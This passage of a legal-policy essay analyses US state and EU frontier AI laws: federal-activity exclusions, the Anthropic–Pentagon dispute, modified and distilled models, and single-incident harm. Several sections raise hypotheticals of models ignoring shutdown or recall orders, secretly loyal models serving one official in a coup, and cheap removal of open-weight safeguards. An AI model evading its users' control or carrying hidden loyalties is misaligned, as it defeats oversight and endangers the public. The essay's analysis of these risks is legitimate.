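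The government's supporters answered that a supplier should not make that choice. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, 2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, criticises suppliers that keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The argument has some force, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. However, it depends on the operations being lawful, which a supplier usually cannot check.

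After Anthropic refused, the department designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes. The district court set aside one designation in August 2026 and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one (The National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

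Neither ruling settles whether the two disputed uses would be lawful, but the appeals court gave considerable weight to the department's own view. The majority described the functions at stake as ones the department "deems contractually authorized and necessary", in a passage quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). An equally deferential state court would seldom call a federal activity unlawful.

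The state exclusion, like the department's contract term, depends on whether the activity is lawful. If an autonomous weapon is lawful, the harm it does is outside the definition, even if the developer believes its model is too unreliable for that use. Mass surveillance would rarely meet the definition even without the exclusion, because surveillance alone does not kill people or destroy property.

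### Contractors and federal contracts

The words "activity of the federal government" clearly cover the work of soldiers and civil servants, but it is less clear whether they cover the work of a company hired by an agency. Suppose a company trains a model for the air force, tests it and installs it on a military network, and officers then use it to plan strikes. The strikes are the government's activity, but the training and testing look like the company's own.

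Two features of SB 53 support treating a company's work under a federal contract as its own activity, not the federal government's. The exclusion does not mention contractors or people acting on the government's behalf, and SB 53 has a separate clause on federal contracts that would be largely unnecessary if all contract work already counted as federal activity. The Supreme Court drew a similar line for state taxes in *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), holding that contractors share the federal government's immunity only if the two are so closely connected that they cannot realistically be viewed as separate. An AI company with millions of other customers would fail that test. A contractor's employee who operates a model under an officer's direct orders is more plausibly part of the government's activity.

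Under a separate clause, section 5(d) of SB 53, the act does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with the requirements of a frontier developer's contract with a federal body. The exclusion changes what counts as a catastrophic risk, whereas section 5(d) suspends duties, whether or not the federal activity is lawful.

"Strictly" suggests that the company must be unable to obey both the contract and the act. A contract that only made compliance awkward, or that didn't address the subject, would not be enough. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect national security, which would resolve many apparent conflicts over secrecy. A more serious conflict could arise from a large developer's own safety plan, which SB 53 requires it to follow. If a developer committed in its plan to monitor every customer for weapons work, and a federal contract prohibited monitoring,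 it could not comply with both, and the duty to follow that part of the plan would not apply.

The clause applies only to a contract with the developer. According to the district court, the defence department had been using Claude Gov through Anthropic's partner platforms since March 2025. A contract between the department and a platform company would not trigger section 5(d), but one made directly with Anthropic could, such as the agreement worth up to $200 million that the department awarded it in July 2025. The clause does not stop a developer and an agency from writing a term to create a conflict. The term need not serve national security, and it can be newer than SB 53.

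This clause comes from SB 1047, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Under that bill, developers' main safety duties did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract. The bill added that the duties still applied to any use outside the contract, even if a federal body had already used or trained the same model. SB 53 omits that sentence, although the words "to the extent" should usually lead to the same result. SB 53 also lets a conflicting contract displace any part of the act, including its whistleblower protections, whereas the clause in SB 1047 did not affect that bill's whistleblower section.

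The New York State Senate's amended RAISE Act has no equivalent clause in its scope and exceptions sections, and the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the version one chamber sent to the other, has none in its operative sections. A developer in those states would have to argue that federal law overrides the state duty, which is harder than pointing to a term in its contract. Its case would be stronger if the government had compelled it to supply a model. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with such an order under the Defense Production Act, a federal law that lets the president direct private companies to meet national defence needs.

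### Governments that train their own models

Because New York and Illinois define "person" as nongovernmental, a federal agency that trained its own frontier model would have no duties under either law. The condition that federal activity must be lawful therefore matters only when a private developer has made the model. If an agency trained the model itself and then used it illegally, neither law would have required anyone to assess the risk.

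The same wording leaves out foreign ministries and state agencies, including those of New York and Illinois. SB 1047 defined "person" almost identically, but SB 53 does not define the word, so it is less clear whether SB 53 would cover a California agency that trained a frontier model. California courts tend not to apply general words to public bodies if doing so would interfere with their sovereign powers, but a duty to publish a safety plan might not interfere enough for that rule to apply.

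Some of the most likely federal developers are legally private. Triad National Security, a limited liability company, runs Los Alamos National Laboratory for the Department of Energy. New York and Illinois count limited liability companies as "persons," so Triad could be a frontier developer if it trained a model with enough computing power. It could then argue that the Constitution protects it from state regulation. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court said that a federal facility carrying out a federal function is shielded from direct state regulation, even if a private company manages it, unless Congress clearly authorizes that regulation.

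### Whether the Constitution required the exclusion

Constitutional law offers an obvious reason for the exclusion, though the legislative record does not explain it. The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes federal law prevail over state law. The Supreme Court derived intergovernmental immunity from this clause, the rule that states may not regulate the federal government's own operations. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the court barred Maryland from taxing a national bank. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), it held that a postal worker driving a government truck did not need the state's driving licence. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), it held that Kentucky could not make federal installations obtain state air-pollution permits without clear permission from Congress.

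Under these cases, a state could not make the Pentagon publish an AI safety plan. But SB 53 puts its duties on private companies, which states have more freedom to regulate. In a similar case, *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the state required out-of-state companies that sold alcohol to military bases to label each bottle and file monthly reports. The Supreme Court upheld the requirements over the federal government's objection that they raised its costs. Under the plurality's test, a state may regulate federal suppliers unless it regulates the government directly or discriminates against the government or those who deal with it.

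The frontier AI laws would probably pass that test without the exclusion. They apply to developers regardless of who their customers are, and mainly require them to assess risks, publish plans and report incidents. They do not prohibit a company from delivering a model to the military. They also differ from the workers' compensation law in *United States v. Washington* (2022), which the court struck down because it singled out people working for the federal government at one nuclear site.

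The best argument that the exclusion was necessary is that states cannot control the federal government by regulating its contractors. In *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court held that Arkansas could not require a state licence from a builder the air force had already chosen. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), a federal appeals court found that California's ban on private detention centres was probably unconstitutional as applied to immigration detention, because it would have let the state override a federal decision. A state law requiring a company to assess how a weapons programme might go wrong could look like state review of that programme. But the company would be assessing its own product, and the government could still use the product however it liked.

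The exclusion is therefore wider than the Constitution required. The redactions SB 53 permits would protect classified information, and section 5(e) already says that the act does not apply where federal law preempts it. The exclusion does avoid lawsuits, and an assessment of classified operations might be too heavily redacted to be useful, but neither reason justifies excluding the unclassified work of civil agencies. A narrower clause could have excluded only classified national security activity and kept the duty to assess what might happen if a government customer broke the law.

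### European exemptions

European lawmakers set different limits on their exclusion. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, much as the US Constitution keeps states out of federal operations. The exemption depends on the system's purpose and applies "regardless of the type of entity" carrying out the activity, so it covers private contractors.

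The word "exclusively" makes the EU exemption narrower than the American one in one respect. The act still covers a system that serves both an army and a hospital service, as well as a military system that someone later uses for civilian work. The military exemption also refers to AI systems, whereas the act's rules on systemic risk apply to general-purpose models. A company that sells a general model to civilian customers therefore keeps its duties for that model when an army buys it too. However, the exemption does not require the military use to be lawful.

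The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence and lets each country exempt activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that these comply with international law and respect the country's "democratic institutions and processes".

| Text | What it exempts | Private contractors | Condition of lawfulness |
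|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | Any activity of the US federal government, civil or military | Not mentioned | Activity must be "lawful" |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Included | None |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3 | National defence; national security activities, if the country so chooses | Not mentioned | None for defence; for national security, international law and respect for democratic institutions |

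The condition in the Council of Europe's convention is more demanding than the word "lawful" alone, because a government can weaken its legislature or courts without breaking its own law. The condition also specifies which body of law applies. However, the convention gives each government considerable room to judge its own compliance, and the defence exclusion has no such condition.

### A military system that kills by mistake

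Suppose the army lets a frontier model choose targets for armed drones. The model mistakes a wedding party for a militia convoy, and a strike kills 60 people. The death toll is above the threshold, and one strike is a single incident. Whether the model's conduct is on the list depends on human oversight. If an officer properly reviewed the target before approving it, the model had meaningful oversight and its conduct is not on the list.

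If nobody reviewed the target, the strike would count only if a human who carried it out would have committed one of the listed crimes, the closest of which is murder. A soldier who fires on civilians after reasonably mistaking them for fighters does not usually commit murder. A reckless soldier might be guilty of manslaughter, which is not on the list. Many fatal errors would therefore fall outside the definition even without the federal exclusion.

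The exclusion then depends on whether the strike was lawful. The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions to check their targets, and it holds commanders responsible only for what they could reasonably have known at the time. An honest mistake can therefore be lawful, but using a system that commanders know to be unreliable may not be. Governments rarely concede that a strike was unlawful. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew mistook for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. The United States later paid compensation to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

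For killings of this kind, the exclusion probably makes little difference, because conduct that would be murder is hardly ever lawful. The exclusion matters more for weapons assistance and cyberattacks, which can be on the list without being crimes. If the drone model had instead ignored an order to return and then killed 60 people, it would have evaded its user's control. The developer should count that risk, because the harm would come from the model's failure to follow the order and not from the army's lawful activity.

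### Officials who use AI to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group take over a state. In the past, anyone attempting this needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers and officials could check their leaders by refusing orders. If AI systems could do the work of these soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need their consent.

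The authors identify three sources of danger. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them instead of to the law. Someone could build secret loyalties into a model, which might then serve that person while appearing to serve its official users. A few people could also have exclusive access to the most capable models for planning, hacking and weapons design. The authors propose auditing models for secret loyalties and adding rules against helping with coups to model specifications and government contracts.

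The argument depends on AI systems becoming capable enough to replace large numbers of people in government and the armed forces. In early 2026, Amodei thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, which suggests that AI could not yet replace large numbers of people in combat. However, a coup might not need robot soldiers. Surveillance and administration require less physical capability, and a leader who controlled them could make organised resistance much harder.

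A coup would be unlawful, so the federal exclusion should not cover it. But preparations for one might be lawful for a long time. An administration can lawfully buy AI systems, use them to replace some departing staff and require the systems to follow orders from the president's appointees. Using the systems to spy on political opponents would probably breach the First or Fourth Amendment, although officials could claim a security reason. Defying a court's final order to release arrested legislators would be plainly illegal, and so would holding office after a term ends, since the Twentieth Amendment sets the hour when a president's term ends.

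Between these extremes, officials would probably claim emergency powers, and courts might take too long to reject the claim. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had illegally seized the country's steel mills. The ruling came about eight weeks after the seizure, which was fast for a court, but a coup could succeed in less time. *Trump v. United States* (2024) also limits criminal trials of former presidents over official acts. This immunity does not make an act lawful, but it removes one way for a court to declare the act illegal.

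A developer must assess foreseeable risks in advance, so it doesn't have to wait for a ruling. If it could foresee that officials might use its model in an illegal and violent takeover, the exclusion would not excuse it from assessing that risk. In practice, though, a company can easily skip that assessment by recording a federal contract as covering lawful uses.

The rest of the definition would exclude most coups anyway. A coup might kill nobody and destroy no property. In a violent coup, murders and assaults by models would not count if officials were directing the models, because the definition excludes those crimes when there is human supervision. A secretly loyal model is more likely to qualify. If it obeyed one official against the agency using it, it would be evading its user's control, and a resulting attack that killed more than 50 people could meet the whole definition.

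## Harm through modified models and other software

A company may build an AI model into an app, connect it to a database or retrain it for a narrow task, and the original developer may never hear of the result. The remaining express exclusion covers some of the harm that can follow. In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), catastrophic risk excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model itself did not materially contribute to the harm. New York and Illinois use the same words.

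Although almost every AI product combines a model with other software, the clause excludes very little, because the main definition already requires material contribution. SB 53 also does not exempt developers from considering what others do with modified versions of their models, though many people believe it does.

### What the software clause adds

Suppose a chemical plant uses a frontier model to write shift reports, while a separate control program runs the valves. A bug in the control program opens the wrong valve and poisons 80 workers. The exclusion covers this accident because the model contributed nothing to it, but the accident would not be a catastrophic risk even without the exclusion. The main definition requires the developer's handling of the model to "materially contribute" to the harm, and writing shift reports is not among the conduct it lists.

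None of the three laws defines material contribution. California's standard jury instruction on causation is a likely guide. It defines a "substantial factor" in causing harm as one that is more than remote or trivial, but need not be the only cause. By that standard, a model that found the weak point in a hospital's network would contribute materially to an attack even if ordinary malware did the damage, but a model that only translated the ransom note probably would not.

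California's Code of Civil Procedure requires judges to give effect, where possible, to every provision of a statute. A developer could therefore argue that the software clause must exclude something that the main definition would otherwise cover.

Reading the clause to require a larger contribution from the model whenever other software is involved would give it an effect, but it would also give "materially contribute" two meanings within one definition, and courts presume that a repeated phrase keeps its meaning. That reading would also weaken the definition in almost every case, because models almost always run with other software.

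A more careful argument relies on a difference in wording. The main definition depends on whether the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model contributes to the harm, whereas the exclusion depends on whether the model itself does. In a hypothetical case, a developer sells a package for running a power station that combines a frontier model with an ordinary control program. The control program fails and 60 people die. During the failure the model ignores an operator's order to shut down, but this makes no difference to the outcome. The incident involves a model evading its user's control, and selling the package arguably contributed to the deaths, but the model did not. The exclusion would remove this risk from the definition, though such cases must be very rare.

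Legislators more likely included the clause as reassurance. The rule against surplus words is only a presumption. In *Rimini Street v. Oracle* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that redundancy is only a clue to a statute's meaning, and that the better reading sometimes includes some. The legislative record also suggests that the clause mattered little. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised the exemptions added to SB 53, it named public information, share value and federal activity, but not other software.

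The redundancy probably arose when Wiener's team adapted the clause from SB 1047, where it had a separate function. According to AGORA, that bill excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to "the other software's ability" to cause the harm. Suppose a model, acting unsupervised, launches malware that could already have shut down a power grid. The launch causes the blackout but adds nothing to what the malware can do, so SB 1047 would have excluded the harm. SB 53 does not exclude it, because launching the malware clearly contributes materially to the blackout.

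SB 1047 had a separate exclusion for harm that the developer's own handling of the model did not cause or materially enable. SB 53 moved that idea into the main definition and changed the software clause to concern the harm itself. After those two changes, the software clause mostly repeated the definition.

The laws do not define "other software". Retraining changes a model's weights, so the result is better described as a modified model than as a model combined with software. The distinction can be unclear for methods that leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in a small separate file, called an adapter, that runs alongside them. The label will seldom matter, because the exclusion does not apply in either case if the frontier model materially contributed to the harm.

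### No exemption for modified models

In a joint letter about SB 53 printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, three trade groups asked the legislature to make clear that a developer's obligations do not extend to models "substantially modified by unaffiliated parties". They argued that accountability would otherwise be muddled and innovation would suffer. The 5 September version they were writing about already contained the software clause, so they evidently did not think that the clause gave them what they wanted. The legislature passed the bill without the sentence they had asked for.

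The definition of "deploy", however, covers making a model available for "modification" and "combination with other software" as well as for use. The main definition counts risk that a developer's deployment materially contributes to, so it includes the risk from letting others modify the model.

That does not make the original developer responsible for everything third parties do. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post critical of the bill, objects that the bill "appears to hold the original developer responsible" and could fine the developer for events outside its control. The post proposes adding a sentence stating that changes by unaffiliated third parties do not trigger new transparency reports. This worry seems misplaced under the enacted text, which requires a frontier developer to publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. If another company modifies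 the model and releases the result, that company is the one deploying it.

The penalties also depend on the developer's own conduct. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a misleading statement, or breaking its own safety plan. Misuse of a modified model is not a violation in itself, but the developer must consider before release whether foreseeable changes to its model could lead to a catastrophe.

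SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk, but does not mention tests of modified versions of a model. A developer could therefore accept that modification is a risk and test only the version it releases. This omission weakens the law more than the software clause does. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, in AGORA's copies, were more specific. SB 1047 required a developer's safety protocol to describe in detail how its tests assessed "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning, giving the model tools and removing its safeguards. The first RAISE Act required a testing procedure to evaluate whether someone could modify the model, combine it with other software or use it to create another frontier model in a way that raised the risk.

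### How SB 1047 divided responsibility

SB 1047 set out when responsibility for a model moved from its first developer to whoever modified it, and legislators changed this rule several times. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) defends the bill against some of its critics but faults the version of 16 May 2024 for letting one company alter another's model indefinitely without taking over any liability.

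An amendment then provided that a model stopped being a derivative of the original once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the original training compute, as quoted in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a blog post on the changes. A later version replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. A bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives that figure without any cost condition. The final text added that the fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million.

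The final bill called the versions that remained tied to the first developer "covered model derivatives". These included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies with changes other than fine-tuning, such as new tools. Fine-tuned copies also counted if the fine-tuning stayed below the threshold. A company whose fine-tuning reached both of its figures became the developer of a new covered model, with its own duties. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, the original developer was still responsible for anything fine-tuned below either figure.

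The legislature almost certainly meant derivatives to include cheaply fine-tuned copies, but the drafting did not quite achieve this. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and its cost "exceeds ten million dollars". Under the literal text, a copy fine-tuned for $500 was neither a derivative nor a new covered model. The first developer would probably have remained responsible anyway, because critical harm also covered harm that the original covered model "materially enabled".

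The threshold exists because most of a model's ability still comes from the first developer after a small modification, whereas much of it may come from the modifier after a very large one. But the amount of computing power used to modify a model doesn't show how dangerous the result is. Brookings noted in 2024 that committed people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, which is too small a modification for any workable compute threshold to catch. SB 1047 would have kept the first developer responsible for small changes, which makes sense if the dangerous ability was in the model before anyone removed the safeguards.

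### The intervening actor in New York's first act

New York's first RAISE Act applied its three-part causation test to harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor." The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct had to be foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of those activities, and prevention had to be possible through alternative design, security measures or safety protocols.

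If a million people download a model, it may be foreseeable that one of them will try to build a weapon. Under the requirement of a probable consequence, a developer could still argue that this was not a *probable* result of releasing the model. The argument might have failed, because courts do not usually take "probable" in such phrases to mean more likely than not, but the first act did not settle the point.

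Under the condition on prevention, a developer that released its weights could argue that the harm was not preventable because nothing would have stopped a determined user from removing the safeguards. This argument has the odd result that weaker available safeguards give the developer a better defence. The natural reply is that "alternative design" and "security measures" include withholding the weights, or training the model so that it never acquires the dangerous knowledge. However, the first act did not specify whether a decision not to release a model counted.

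The test applied only when a person inflicted the harm. If a modified model had caused a disaster on its own, the developer could not have relied on the test but could still have disputed whether its model had "caused or materially enabled" the harm.

The amended RAISE Act repealed the whole of the first act, including this test. In the New York State Senate's text, two of the three conditions have close equivalents. Material contribution replaces the substantial factor, and the risk must be "foreseeable", but the other person's conduct need not be a probable consequence. The third condition, preventability, has no equivalent, so a developer can no longer leave out a risk because it could not have prevented it. This change suits a law based on disclosure, because the public has most reason to know about the dangers that a developer cannot prevent.

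Section 1427(3) of the amended act preserves a large developer's right to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. This does not replace the three-part test, since the first act had almost the same provision alongside that test. The provision concerns what a developer may argue when the state alleges harm, and does not change which risks the developer must assess. SB 53 and the engrossed Illinois bill contain no such provision.

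### One modified model under each text

Suppose developer A, which has billions of dollars in revenue, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and releases the weights. Company B fine-tunes the model with 2 × 10^24 operations so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and publishes the result. A user of B's version gets expert-level help with a chemical weapon that no public source provides, and the resulting attack kills or seriously injures 120 people.

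B's fine-tuning used less than 1% of the computing power that A used. SB 1047 paired 10^26 operations with a cost of $100 million. At that ratio, A would have spent about $300 million and B about $2 million.

| Text | Does A owe duties? | Does B owe duties? | Does the risk count for A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes | No; its fine-tuning is below both figures | Yes, probably through the original model, because of the drafting slip on cheap fine-tuning |
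| RAISE Act as first passed | Yes | No | Only if A's release passes the three-part test |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | Yes | No | Yes, if the risk is foreseeable and material |
| EU AI Act, with the Commission's guidelines | Yes | No, not as a model provider | Yes, as part of assessing systemic risk |

Under SB 53, A's case is fairly simple. A deployed the model for modification, removing safeguards is a well-known practice, and the ability the attacker used came from A's training. The deaths arose from one incident in which a frontier model gave expert-level help with a weapon. B's version still counts as a frontier model because the compute total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning.

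The answer might change if B had taught the model something new, for example by training it on specialised chemical data that A had deliberately left out. A would argue that the dangerous knowledge was B's. But A's model would still have supplied the general ability to reason about that knowledge and explain it, and a contribution does not have to be the only one. A would have a better argument on foreseeability if B's data were secret or very unusual.

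The definition does not exclude A's contribution on the ground that B could have used another company's open model with the same result. The public-information exclusion does not count rival foundation models as public sources, so it would be strange to discount A's contribution because one was available.

### Why company B is not a frontier developer

Some guides to SB 53 could give B the impression that it is covered, because B did some training on a model with a cumulative total of 3.02 × 10^26 operations. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, describes a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model, and counts "cumulative compute across initial training and subsequent fine-tuning" toward the threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes the threshold as cumulative.

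The cumulative rule determines whether a model is a frontier model. For a person to be a frontier developer, SB 53 separately requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. B used 2 × 10^24 operations, or 2% of the threshold.

The rule against surplus words is a strong argument for excluding A's total from B's. The threshold's technical specifications include the cumulative rule, so one could argue that B should inherit A's total. But then anyone who fine-tuned a frontier model for an afternoon would be a frontier developer, and the words about what the person has used would have no effect. Excluding A's total also fits the legislature's finding that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

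The size of B's computers makes no difference, because the statute's definition of a frontier developer depends on actual or intended use of computing power. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection instead described a frontier developer as someone with "access to" the necessary computing power, which might include a company that owned a huge data centre but used little of it.

The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". This probably refers to the person's own computing power too, but it is less explicit than California's wording.

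If B had previously trained a frontier model of its own, it would already be a frontier developer, and its version of A's model would be another frontier model that it had deployed. A leading AI company that modifies a rival's open model therefore owes duties for the result, while a start-up that makes the same change owes none.

The rules also leave a gap when different companies train a model in stages. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and a second adds 3 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model, but neither company has used 10^26 operations. If neither has trained a larger model, the finished model has no frontier developer, and its dangers are not catastrophic risks under any of the three laws.

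### The European one-third guideline

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "providers" of general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification as likely to meet this test if it uses more than one third of the computing power that went into training the original.

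One third of A's training compute is 10^26 operations, fifty times what B used, so B does not become a provider. The guidelines also have a fallback for modifiers that do not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. If the original model poses systemic risk, they compare their own compute with one third of the 10^25 operations at which the act presumes such risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24. B is below this figure as well.

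The European and Californian thresholds happen to be the same in this example, but they would differ for other models. If A had used 3 × 10^25 operations, a modifier would reach the European threshold at 10^25, while California would not cover it until it had used 10^26 operations itself. If A had used 10^27, the European threshold would rise to about 3.3 × 10^26, and a modifier could be covered in California before it was covered in Europe.

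A proportional threshold reflects how much of the finished model is the modifier's work, but it makes the largest models the hardest for a modifier to become responsible for. The European approach is milder for modifiers who cross the threshold, because a recital to the AI Act limits their duties to the modification, for example by adding to the existing documentation. Under the American laws, a modifier has the full set of duties for its size if it counts as a frontier developer, and otherwise has none.

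### Distillation

Distillation passes abilities from one model to another without copying the first model's weights. A developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek released several small reasoning models that it had made by fine-tuning existing open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger R1 model.

The first RAISE Act's definition of a frontier model expressly included a model made by applying "knowledge distillation" to a larger frontier model. The smaller model had to have similar or equivalent capabilities, and its training compute had to cost more than $5 million.

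This provision had limited reach because the act imposed duties only on "large developers," which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling someone else's model would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The provision would mainly have affected the biggest companies, which could not have escaped the act by training a very large model for internal use and selling only a smaller distilled version.

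The amended RAISE Act dropped the distillation rule, and SB 53 never had one. Under the definition the two laws share, a distilled model counts as a frontier model only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations. The cumulative rule adds the compute used to train a "preceding foundation model" that a developer modifies. But a model trained on another model's outputs is not a modified version of that model, so the larger model's training compute does not seem to count.

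The definition also affects what the original developer must do. Suppose that, instead of fine-tuning A's model, B had used its answers to train a much smaller model with the same dangerous ability. A's model would have contributed to the attack, perhaps decisively. But the definition requires an incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, and the smaller model would not be a frontier model. A could try to prevent such distillation for commercial reasons, but the three laws would not require it to assess the danger.

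The definition requires a frontier model to give the help, carry out the conduct or evade control, and A's model would have done none of these in the attack. A regulator might argue that A's model was involved because its answers trained the smaller one, but that stretches the text. The definition therefore covers fine-tuned copies but mostly excludes distilled ones, even when they are equally dangerous. Restoring a rule like New York's would close this gap for the largest companies, though it would be difficult to measure whether two models have "similar or equivalent capabilities".

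### Whether safeguards survive the release of weights

Once a company publishes a model's weights, the only safeguards left are those built into the model, mainly its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests.

That tendency is fragile. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, an expert review chaired by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove than those on closed models, so a large developer could now hardly argue that their removal is unforeseeable.

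In August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported on models they had trained from the start on data without certain hazardous biology. These models withstood far larger amounts of hostile retraining than models whose developers had added safeguards afterwards, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. The models were small by frontier standards, so the results may not carry over to models hundreds of times larger.

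A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone supplies, for instance through a search tool. If a user connects such a model to a database of specialist papers and the model explains the facts in them, the developer might invoke the software clause by arguing that the database caused the harm. But if the model's explanation made the facts usable, it materially contributed to the harm and the clause would not apply. If the model merely displayed a page that the user could already read, the clause might apply, although the public-information exclusion would often cover the same output.

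A developer can also test what modification could do to a model before releasing it. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They found that it performed below OpenAI's best closed model at the time and added at most slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open models. OpenAI was judging its own product, and its comparison with other open models would not be enough under SB 53, which doesn't excuse a risk just because rivals pose it too. But the exercise shows that a well-funded developer can assess what B might do.

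### The open-source developers' case

Developers of open models argue that the law should hold people responsible for what they control. The trade groups told California's legislature that downstream developers "routinely" adapt and fine-tune models, sometimes in ways that increase the risk. A company that publishes weights cannot inspect or withdraw these versions. If it has to assess the danger of every version, it may decide not to publish, and researchers and small companies would lose access to models they can study and adapt. The committee's staff acknowledged part of this benefit, noting that independent experts cannot examine the inner workings of closed tools.

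SB 1047 had raised similar fears. According to Brookings, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who later co-led the governor's working group, objected that the bill's shutdown requirement would destroy open-source AI because developers cannot switch off models that others have downloaded. Legislators eventually limited the requirement to models under the developer's control. Li also objected that developers would have to "predict every possible use" of a model.

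These objections have less force against SB 53 because it has no shutdown requirement and limits catastrophic risk to foreseeable and material risks, so nobody has to predict every use. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explanation of the bill on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that large open and closed developers have the same duties, and that the thresholds spare small open-source projects. It describes an earlier version of the bill with a revenue threshold of $100 million. The enacted threshold of $500 million spares more of these projects from the heavier duties.

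There is also a good reason to count modifications against the original developer. It knows more than anyone else about what the model can do, and it alone decides whether to publish the weights. Publication can't be reversed, so the developer has to assess the model beforehand. If modified versions did not count, a company could publish a dangerous model with superficial safeguards and report only on how the safeguarded version behaved. Open models would then receive less scrutiny than closed ones, although their safeguards are easier to remove.

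The trade groups have a stronger case when they complain that the law leaves out the rest of the supply chain. In the example, A has to consider what someone like B might do, but B has no such duty, even if B removes the safeguards on purpose and advertises the fact. Changing the compute threshold would not solve this, because the most dangerous modifications can be among those that need the least compute.

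A legislature could instead impose a limited duty on anyone who knowingly removes safeguards from a frontier model, or trains it for one of the listed kinds of conduct, and then distributes it. The duty could follow the European approach and cover only the modification, and it might require no more than a public description of the change and its foreseeable risks. Safety researchers would need an exemption because they often remove safeguards to test a model. The duty would not stop anonymous modifiers or those in other countries, so it could only supplement the original developer's assessment.

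## The single-incident requirement and diffuse harm

A risk that no express exclusion covers can still fall outside the definition, because the deaths or losses must arise "from a single incident". A frontier model's theft of $1.2 billion in one raid on a bank can meet this condition, but theft of the same sum through hundreds of small frauds probably cannot. The condition leaves out most diffuse harm, which is large in total but spread over many events, victims or years.

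### What counts as an incident

None of the three laws defines "incident". The word has no entry in the lists of definitions in AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, or the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill.

All three laws define "critical safety incident", the term for events that developers must report. Using that definition to interpret "incident" in the definition of catastrophic risk would be circular, because one kind of critical safety incident is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".

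Each state's reporting rules require a report to include "the date of the critical safety incident", so legislators apparently had in mind something that happens on a particular day. An explosion fits that description better than a year of thefts. This is weak evidence, though, because a developer could give the day on which a long campaign began.

The word "single" matters more because it limits the definition to one incident. "An incident" might have covered several, since general rules of interpretation in all three states let a singular word in a statute include the plural.

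The harm must arise from a single incident, but it doesn't have to happen all at once. Suppose a terrorist uses a model's expert help to release a virus at one airport, and the virus kills people in forty countries over two years. Every death arises from one release, so the definition covers the pandemic.

The same reasoning could apply to a model that evades its developer's control and then does damage for months. Evading control is itself on the list of conduct, and all the later damage arguably arises from that one escape, though a developer might argue that each later theft or attack is a new incident. This is probably the broadest way for spread-out harm to meet the single-incident requirement.

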